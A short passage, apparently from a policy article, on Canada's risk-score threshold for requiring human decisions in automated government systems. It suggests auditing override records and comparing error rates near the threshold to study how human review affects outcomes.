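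Records of human overrides, which Canada's draft amendments required, could help detect this if departments also audited a sample of the decisions that officers accepted.

Researchers could also use Canada's scores to test the rule. Systems that score 48% and 52% should pose similar risks, but only those above the threshold need a human to make the final decision. If the government published error rates along with the scores, researchers could compare the rates on either side of the threshold and estimate how human decisions affect them. With few systems near the threshold, they might have to combine several years of data to see a difference.
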